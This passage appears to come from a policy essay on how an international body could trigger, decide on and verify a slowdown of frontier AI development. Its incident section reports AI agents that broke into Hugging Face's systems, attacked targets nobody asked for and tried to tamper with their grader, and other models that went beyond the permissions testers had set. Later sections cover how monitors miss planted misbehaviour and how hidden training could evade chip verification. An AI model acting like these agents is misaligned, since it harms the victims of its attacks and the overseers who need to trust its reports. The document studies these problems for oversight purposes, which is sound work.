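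Open weights also make it unclear whose model belongs in the class. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the compute total includes the original training and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a company publishes a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, and a university student fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^24 more, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. Read literally, the act might make the student a frontier developer, while the company that did 98 percent of the training stays outside the class.

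Barnett would count a model as dangerous if someone could modify it into a dangerous one. This is the right test for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. But it could cover a great many models, since nobody knows what modifications people will discover. A workable version would give testers a fixed amount of compute, say 1 percent of what was used to train the original model, and classify the model by the most dangerous version they could produce.

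The Centre for Future Generations wanted governments to prohibit the open release of any model at or above 10^25 operations. Lehane warned against "open-weights policy by another name" and argued that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. He has a point about models whose abilities are already widely available, because holding them back would protect nobody. The first open model with a new dangerous skill is different, because nobody can undo a mistaken release, whereas a mistaken delay loses some months. The body could reasonably set a lower threshold for publishing weights than for training a model or selling access to it.

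### Changing the class without a new treaty

Legislators have been reluctant to let anyone else move their thresholds. An early version of California's bill allowed the attorney general to adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers replaced this with yearly recommendations to the legislature, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Illinois's first report with suggested changes is due in January 2029. If efficiency improves even threefold a year, a developer will by then need only about a tenth of today's computing power for the same result. The July 2026 version of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let a regulator "increase" the compute threshold but not lower it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This would spare small developers as chips get cheaper, but it would not help with models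 that become dangerous below the threshold.

The EU lets the European Commission change its 10^25 figure in either direction, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar shortcut for its schedules. If its 41-member Executive Council recommends a change, the change passes unless a country objects within 90 days, in which case all the members decide. The members first amended the schedules in November 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. The new listing took effect in June 2020, 27 months after attackers used one of these agents in the English city of Salisbury.

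Proposals for AI treaties include similar powers. Scher and colleagues would allow their thresholds to be changed after the agreement takes effect. Miotti and Wasil, whose plan Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to reset the threshold. Meeting once a year would be too slow if efficiency improves by close to 60-fold a year.

A purely advisory body could move faster, because it could put a new definition in every recommendation without any parliament's approval. In the grid example, it could cover every model that passes the test for taking over a grid, and every training run above a stated fraction of the computing power used to train the smallest of the three models. The fraction has to allow for six months of improvement in training methods. If training efficiency triples in a year, it improves about 1.7-fold in six months, so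 a limit of one-half would leave a small margin. If it improves 60-fold in a year, the limit would have to be about one-eighth.

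## What evidence would justify the advice, and who would decide?

Even with a workable definition of which systems to slow, the body would need grounds for advising a slowdown. It could name triggers in advance, meaning findings or events that would oblige its experts to investigate and its decision-makers to meet. They might still make no recommendation, so the bar for a trigger can be fairly low.

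Company policies and proposals for new institutions suggest four triggers: a dangerous capability, an unusual rate of progress, a serious incident, and safeguards that fall behind. All four came up in 2026, so the year is a useful test of them.

### A dangerous capability

In the grid example, the trigger is the evaluators' report of a dangerous capability. Testers can define such a capability in advance, and it is easy to see why it matters. The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, which worried Amodei in June 2026, would probably have set off this kind of trigger.

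A dangerous capability does not always call for a slowdown. If the danger comes from outsiders misusing a model, its developer can restrict access and continue training. Slowing development makes more sense if the model is dangerous even inside the company, or if rivals will have the same capability before defenders are ready. The body would therefore have to assess both what the model can do and how long defensive work, such as repairs to the power grid, will take.

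The tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, warned that the skills most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a much better model scores hardly any higher, so a trigger tied to that test may never go off.

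### An unusual rate of progress

Anthropic's safety policy already has a trigger of this kind, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The trigger requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

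METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying how fast the company was improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

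Whether these figures meet a threshold of two depends on the standard of proof. The best estimate is just below two, and the interval includes two. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A body that had to show that progress had doubled would have waited for more data, while one that had to investigate unless it could rule out a doubling would have started at once. A threshold of 1.5 would have avoided much of the argument, since even the low end of METR's main interval is at least 1.5.

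Anthropic's account changed within months. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. An unpublished version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

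In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, argued on 6 November that it already had. In an amended securities filing later that month, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. If the policy had only covered observed acceleration, the company could still have said that it had not met the threshold.

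Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because AI may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. But a company that can truthfully make either statement should not decide by itself whether a trigger has been met.

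Published results alone would not have settled whether AI progress was accelerating. The research group Epoch AI found that three of four public measures showed faster progress than a steady trend since 2023 would predict. It linked this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but could not determine a growth rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the unreleased models.

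Cotra worked out that doubling the pace of capability progress would take a much larger increase in research labour. Suppose capability improves by 10 points a year, 4 from more training compute and 6 from better methods. If compute keeps adding 4, doubling the total to 20 requires 16 points from better methods, about 2.7 times as many as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra's own range was four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

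Cotra called this estimate very uncertain. METR also measured only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. But if the estimate is roughly right, better models will speed up researchers further, and a body that waited for proof of one doubling might not get it until the next was well under way.

### A serious incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wrote that some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The agents also tried to tamper with the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

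The incident would therefore have set off a trigger based on conduct, but not one based on damage, such as a number of deaths or a billion dollars in losses. Aviation investigators similarly treat a near-collision as a serious incident even if both aircraft land safely. Amodei worried that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage, and that one might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival, but wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

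Lehane's proposed definition could serve as a starting point. Under it, companies would have to notify victims when a model gets around another organisation's security without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would easily meet this definition.

Several lesser incidents might meet it too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The tests were misconfigured, and the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. In 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment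 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

If every such case started a full inquiry, the body would soon have more inquiries than its staff could handle. It could open one only when agents knowingly broke a rule, or when the same behaviour by a more capable model could have caused a disaster. The Hugging Face attack, as the UN panel describes it, meets both tests. Whether it also justified a slowdown depends partly on its cause, which the panel and its critics dispute.

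An incident can trigger the advice only if somebody notices it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three incidents. That search had missed a set of records, and Anthropic found a fourth incident there in August, seven months after it happened. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Few companies would search that thoroughly unless someone required it.

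### Safeguards that fall behind

Anthropic judged in August that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the same judgment as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

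This is probably the strongest evidence from 2026 for a trigger. If limited capability is the main reason a model is safe, that reason weakens with each new model. Two weeks later, METR found that new capability was arriving about twice as fast. But the October review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions.

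Other reviews support the same conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems.

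The body could measure safeguards by having testers plant misbehaviour and count how much the monitors miss. It should consider both the number and the percentage missed. Suppose monitors catch 95 of 100 harmful actions in March. By September, agents do ten times as much work, and the monitors catch 800 of 1,000. The catch rate has fallen from 95 to 80 percent, but the number of harmful actions missed has risen from 5 to 200.

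This trigger bears most directly of the four on whether a slowdown would help, because companies could use the extra time to repair the safeguards. Fast progress matters mainly because it leaves less time for those repairs.

### A rule for deciding

After the investigation, somebody has to decide whether the danger justifies the advice. A simple rule needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance of a catastrophe if development continues at its present pace
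- *L*, the cost of that catastrophe
- *r*, the share of the risk that a slowdown would remove
- *C*, the cost of slowing down
- *q*, the chance that the companies comply
- *K*, the credibility the body loses by giving the advice

A slowdown prevents an expected loss of *r* × *p* × *L* and costs *C*, but only if the companies comply. The body pays *K* either way. It should therefore advise a slowdown when

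*q*(*rpL* − *C*) > *K*.

Suppose a catastrophe would be 100 times as harmful as the slowdown, so *L* is 100 and *C* is 1, and the slowdown would remove a fifth of the risk, so *r* is 0.2. If giving advice does the body no harm, it should advise a slowdown when *p* is above 5 percent. If the companies are only 50 percent likely to comply and *K* is 0.5, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

| Chance of compliance | Bar for *p* if *K* = 0 | Bar if *K* = 0.5 | Bar if *K* = 1 |
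|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 25% | 5% | 15% | 25% |

If the body loses nothing when companies ignore its advice, the chance that they will comply does not affect how much evidence it needs before advising a slowdown. But as soon as its credibility is at stake, a body that expects to be ignored needs much stronger evidence.

The answer depends heavily on *L*, and no experiment can determine its correct value. Someone who has human extinction in mind might say that a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as a slowdown. The 5 percent bar would then fall to 0.05 percent, and almost any worrying evidence would be enough.

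Nobody can measure *p* either. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, predicted in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. It also notes that many people are sceptical. The rule can still show which disagreements matter. If experts' estimates of *p* range from 12 to 40 percent and the threshold is 10 percent, they don't need to agree on *p*, because every estimate is above the threshold.

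The rule leaves out several things. It treats compliance as all or nothing, although two companies might slow down while a third does not. The body can also lose credibility by staying silent before a disaster it saw coming. The rule does not include the option of waiting a month for another test, which might be better. It adds up losses regardless of who bears them, so a patient who waits longer for a new drug counts the same as a shareholder. And it assumes that slowing down reduces the danger, which critics of pauses dispute.

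### Who should decide?

Scientists are best placed to estimate *p* and *r*. Governments have more right to decide how large a loss their people should accept to avoid a disaster, and diplomats probably know more about who will comply. This is a reason to divide the decision among the three groups.

A panel of independent experts, like the UN's, could act quickly, but a government could easily dismiss its advice as the opinion of a few professors. At the WHO, the director-general decides after hearing from a committee. This is also fast, and it makes one person accountable, but that person would come under enormous pressure if a recommendation could cost companies billions. A board of states would have the most authority, but judging by the IAEA's handling of Iran, it would also be the slowest.

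The body could let its director issue advice for 30 days, based on a published finding by the experts. The advice would stand unless the board voted to withdraw it, so a slow board would leave it in place. WTO members similarly adopt a panel's ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The United States and China might well refuse to join on these terms, even though the advice would not bind them and would last only 30 days.

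Longer advice would need a board vote. A simple majority could pass it over the objections of the two countries where most frontier developers are based, but those developers would probably ignore it. With *K* at 0.5 and the other figures as before, the threshold for *p* is about 8 percent if both governments' support makes compliance 80 percent likely, and 30 percent if their opposition lowers the likelihood of compliance to 10 percent. Giving each of the two countries a veto would ensure that any advice had their support, but either could then block advice aimed mainly at its own companies.

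A double majority like the ozone treaty's would require agreement from a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of the rest. If only two countries have such developers, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto. A two-thirds vote without vetoes would be better for advice, as the worst outcome is that somebody ignores it. The two countries would probably not join a body that could issue binding orders unless they had a veto.

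The voting method matters among experts too. Suppose the threshold for recommending a slowdown is 10 percent, and on a panel of nine, five members put *p* at 2 percent and four put it at 25 percent. If each member votes on their own estimate, the panel rejects a slowdown five to four. If they average their estimates, they get about 12 percent and recommend one. Averaging makes more sense when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, but it also lets one extreme estimate shift the result more than a single vote could. The founding agreement should specify the method before anyone knows which side each method would favour.

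The panel should publish any disagreement among its members. If the body hid its disagreements, the first leaked dissent would do far more damage than a published one. When the US Federal Reserve announces a change in interest rates, its statement names the committee members who voted against it. Investors cope with this, and it shows them how firm the decision is. METR also disclosed that its staff disagreed about how much Anthropic had sped up.

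Decisions also have to keep up with the companies' progress. At twice the old pace, the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic covered as much progress as 22 weeks used to. Evaluators who already worked there could have reported sooner.

### Seeing the evidence without spreading it

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, since a report that helped rivals catch up would work against its own purpose, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for the main conclusion. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

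In an earlier pilot inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could publish almost everything that mattered to its conclusions. METR was assessing whether agents might escape their developers' control. How fast a company is improving its methods is a much more valuable secret, so evidence about it would be harder to publish.

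An international body has a harder problem, since the American government would not let Chinese officials read Anthropic's research secrets, nor would China let American officials read its companies' secrets. A small technical team could see everything at each company and answer a fixed list of questions: whether progress has exceeded 1.5 times the baseline, how sure the team is, and what the company withheld. The board would receive the answers but not the data. Each government would have to trust evaluators working in the other's companies, which might be easier if some evaluators came from third countries.

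The body would also need the power to decide what it investigates. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. METR complained, but an evaluator that depends on a company's permission cannot make the company go through with a check.

### Could the leading companies write the rules?

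Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He believes that Amodei is sincere but that the company would revise the plan whenever it got in the way. Anthropic does set the threshold for automated research that it has to obey, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to that threshold. The new version may well be better.

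A slowdown can favour the leader even if everyone follows the same rule. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on a capability index and its rival scores 80. If a cap lets both grow by 50 percent a year, they will score 225 and 180 after two years, and the rival cannot overtake. If the body instead asks everyone to stop at 120, the rival can catch up. The leader will tend to prefer the cap on growth, which is the kind OpenAI proposed in 2023. That cap may still be the right choice, but the company that gains most from a rule should not choose it.

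Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of that while working beside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply to join them, and that evaluators whom the industry pays well will depend on it. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Karpf thinks bank supervisors work better because the law places them in banks and backs them with heavy fines.

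METR's work at Anthropic supports some of this criticism. During that period, one member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, but it acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models, along with tokens for using them. It also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Even so, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November. An evaluator can evidently criticise a company it depends on, at least when that company has promised to tolerate criticism.

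Mixed funding would solve much of the pay problem. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the money for an American standards body. For an international one, governments could charge the companies a compulsory levy, add their own money and commit both for several years, so that no single company or country could punish an unwelcome finding. The sums are small by the industry's standards. Paying 300 evaluators $400,000 each would cost $120 million a year, about a tenth of 1 percent of the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

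Mowshowitz interprets the same filing as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI helps to build its own successors. An Anthropic employee who voted on a limit to automated research would therefore be voting on the company's business plan. The body could easily adopt a recusal rule that bars from voting anyone who holds shares in an AI company or has worked for one in the past two years, but this would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. They could still give evidence and answer questions, then leave the room.

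Outside experts would help prevent a less obvious kind of capture. Karpf calls AI safety a very small world, and people who have spent years together worrying about catastrophe may agree too readily that one is near. The panel should therefore include some informed sceptics and people who know about power grids, epidemics or aircraft accidents. These members would sometimes slow the panel down. But if a company's internal evidence alarmed them too, governments would find their warning much harder to dismiss than another from people who had been warning for years.

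### Ending a slowdown

Advice should expire automatically. In the grid example it ends on 1 October, and the body would have to vote again, on new evidence, to extend it. An end date means that supporters need a majority to continue a slowdown, rather than opponents needing one to stop it. The whaling moratorium shows how long a temporary measure can last without an end date. The body could also raise the required majority as extensions accumulate, for example from a simple majority for the first to two-thirds for any that would take the total beyond a year.

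If the advice has only an end date, a company can do nothing and wait for it to pass. The advice should therefore include conditions for lifting it early, which would give companies a reason to work on the problem. These conditions should match whatever triggered the process. If the trigger was a dangerous capability, the body might wait for grid operators to finish their repairs. If it was an incident, the developer would have to find the cause and show that the same agents no longer behave that way. If it was weak safeguards, the condition might be that monitors miss no more than five planted actions in a thousand.

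If nobody can meet the conditions for ending a slowdown, it becomes a ban. Requiring "proof that the model is safe" would have this effect, since no current test can provide such proof. Conditions can also be too easy to meet, particularly if companies run the tests themselves. The evaluators who first warned of the danger may not be the best judges either, because they might be reluctant to admit that they overreacted. A different team could check whether the companies had met the conditions, using tests that neither the companies nor the first team had seen.

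If the body lifted all the restrictions at once, three companies might start their largest training runs immediately. It could instead allow training to resume first, with evaluators watching, then let the companies use the new models in their own research, and allow public release last. At each step the evaluators would repeat the test that had prompted the slowdown, and the body could stop there if the problem had returned.

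## How could anyone check that the slowdown was happening?

In the grid example, three companies are supposed to hold back their models and train nothing larger from April to October. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but outsiders can't see training. Each company would want to know whether its rivals had stopped or shrunk their large training runs, whether their research had really slowed, and whether anyone was continuing at a hidden site.

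Large training runs are the easiest of these to check because they need so much equipment. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 percent of that in training. To complete 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds), a company would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

With cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". In other words, outsiders can find it, withhold it and count it, but they can't do any of these things with an idea for a better algorithm.

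| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company declarations | Planned and current training runs | Whatever the company leaves out | Some safety reports required by law |
| Chip registry, sales records | Who owns how many chips | Smuggled chips; what any chip is doing | Sales records and export licences, but no international registry |
| Power data, satellite images | Large data centres, declared or not | Small sites; what the chips are doing | In use |
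| On-site inspection | Chips present and, with computer access, their work | Undeclared sites | No international system |
| Records or devices that attest chip use | What a particular chip ran | Chips without the device; tampering | Parts on sale; complete systems still research |
| Embedded evaluators | Research practice and use of AI | Projects hidden from them | Working at Anthropic |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Projects whose staff stay silent | Legal protection in a few places |

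### What companies declare

Chan and Huamani point out that most information about AI and its risks still comes from the companies that build it. A company's declaration is easy to collect and gives inspectors a specific claim to test, as North Korea's plutonium declaration did.

Declarations work best when they contain numbers. Brinsa points out that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up the company's research. A body should therefore ask how many chips each project used and on which dates, rather than whether research has slowed.

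Governments could also exchange declarations. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline gives neither government a way to check what the other reports.

### Can inspectors count chips as they count plutonium?

Chip accounts would work much like nuclear accounts. If a company starts the year with 200,000 chips, buys 80,000 and scraps 10,000, it should have 270,000. If inspectors find only 235,000, the missing 35,000 are enough for the 90-day training run above. That run needs about 32,000 chips, so this number could serve as the equivalent of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material.

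Chips are in some ways easier to track than plutonium. They can carry serial numbers, and they don't get stuck in pipes during processing, as plutonium does. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Hidden chips also lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear, whereas plutonium stays usable for decades.

But companies own AI chips legally and in huge numbers. If a country without nuclear weapons has undeclared plutonium, that alone is a violation, whereas a warehouse of AI chips may be serving an online shop. Even a registry that missed only 1 percent of 10 million chips would leave out 100,000, enough for three large training runs at once.

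No such registry exists, and smugglers have already evaded export controls on some chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China also makes its own chips, which outsiders could not count without its help.

Scher and colleagues argue that a registry should cover existing chips as well as new ones because, even if new chips soon vastly outnumber old ones, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies track down existing chips. They doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since China would assume that the United States was hiding chips and vice versa.

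### Power meters and satellites

Satellite images show data centres under construction, along with their cooling equipment and electrical substations. Epoch AI has used such images and public permits to estimate the capacity of large American data centres. Governments have much better satellites and could do this without a company's consent.

The images do not show what the chips are doing, but a power meter might give a clue. In a training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. When chips answer customers' questions, power use follows demand and usually dips at night. But data-centre operators have started smoothing out the swings from training to protect the electricity grid, so steady power use would not prove that training had stopped.

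### Inspecting what the chips did

An inspector visiting a data centre can count the chips but cannot see what they are calculating. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and that the company keep a full record of each training run. Inspectors could match the fingerprints to the record, then rerun short stretches of training to confirm that the record was genuine.

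Inspectors would need to examine only a small sample of chips. Suppose a company has a million registered chips and secretly uses 30,000 of them, or 3 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 100 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used in the run is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. This only works if the company cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose, and it doesn't cover chips outside the registry.

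Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Nvidia's recent chips can produce a signed statement of the basic software they are running, and in December 2025 the company said it had built optional software for checking a chip's location. But these features mainly protect customers, and during a slowdown a chip's owner may be the one trying to cheat. In October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from server processors. This also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

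*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent approaches to verification that states could eventually combine. Three use chip features or devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. The paper warns that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices could later replace some of the visits. They add that even good devices will not help if inspectors do not know where the chips are, because an owner could refuse to install the software.

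### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators can observe research as well as hardware, and Amodei called embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic announced its first partner on 18 September 2026, six days after that essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The two companies had no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a stake in the industry's growth.

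In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a place to work and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and in early talks with Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). By then Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

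The new terms are better than those under which Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can no longer veto publication. Anthropic can still remove sensitive details, but METR may disclose that details were removed and whether any finding depended on them. In November METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

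These evaluators were assessing risk and acceleration, but their work suggests that a slowdown would be hard to confirm from results alone. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated a doubling but would not have been surprised if the true factor had been nearer 1.3 or 3. If Anthropic then halved its pace, the evaluators would estimate a factor of 1, and with the same relative uncertainty, anything from 0.65 to 1.5 would be plausible. The two ranges overlap, so the evaluators could not be sure that the pace had changed.

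Specific actions would be much easier to check. If a company promises not to use a new model in research for 14 days, evaluators can check the logs to see who used it, compare the training schedule with the chips' records, and ask researchers what they are working on. These checks require information about computing power and training, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive, so evaluators could report only whether the company had complied.

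Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the point about authority still applies, because a company that can send evaluators away can stop them from checking a slowdown whenever it wants.

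### What happened when supervisors sat inside banks

Amodei cites banking as the precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators have long kept permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks. By law the examiners can see a bank's books and the bank cannot make them leave, but their record is mixed.

In 2012 one federal regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. They did not grasp the size of the London traders' bets until the press reported on them, and the bank lost more than $6 billion. Examiners had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as at similar banks, and concluded that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the problems.

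Six evaluators could easily miss one project at a company with thousands of employees. They would be more likely to find it if they closely examined projects chosen at random and could speak to any employee without a manager present.

### People who report a hidden project

An employee may be the only source of information about a secret site. California's frontier AI law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a danger, but it does not protect a technician who notices an unexplained rack of chips. The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

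Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview many of them and notice if some disappeared from public view. These checks would help, but even a large programme can stay secret for years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

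A worker who reported a secret military AI project to an international body would probably be committing a serious crime at home. The body could accept anonymous reports, but it could not protect the worker from their own government. It would also have to check each report, because a rival could send false ones.

### Progress that needs few chips

Better algorithms gradually make large training runs harder to detect. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the number of chips needed falls from 32,000 to about 18,500 after six months and 1,200 after three years. Those 1,200 chips would use less than two megawatts and would be easy to hide in an ordinary office park. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power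 needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

This is a serious problem for a halt lasting decades but a smaller one for a six-month delay. The body could still check whether companies were using their chips for large experiments. To detect forbidden research, Scher and colleagues suggest letting medium-sized training runs use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in such a run would then be evidence that someone had been doing research elsewhere.

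### Training spread over many sites

Developers can also divide a training run among several places. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using up to 14 groups of eight H100 chips on three continents. By the formula given earlier, the training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. Yet each group had half as many chips as their proposal would allow outside a monitored facility.

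Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete 10^24 operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Five such groups working together could finish in one year if slow connections didn't delay them. Completing 10^26 operations in a year would take about 500 groups, and somebody would have to buy all those chips without attracting attention. Scattered training is therefore a greater threat to a strict ban than to a slowdown at the frontier. A large company might divide a run among a few declared data centres, so inspectors would have to add up the work done at all of them.

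### Chips that switch from serving customers to training

Companies use many of the same chips for training and for inference (running a finished model). A company could move 3 percent of its chips from serving customers to a secret training run, and its customers might notice only slightly slower answers. Training can also involve inference. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary use.

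Engineers could make it harder to switch chips from running models to training them by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A few dozen linked chips can run a large model, but training one usually requires thousands that exchange data quickly. However, this would require rewiring data centres, and it would hinder reinforcement learning less because that needs less data exchange.

In the grid example, the dangerous models already exist, so the companies could use them for research without training anything new. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do harm through inference, or automate much of AI research, governments have to control inference as well as training. Inspectors would then need to know which tasks each company's agents were doing, which would reveal far more than a count of chips.

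### Inspecting without learning secrets

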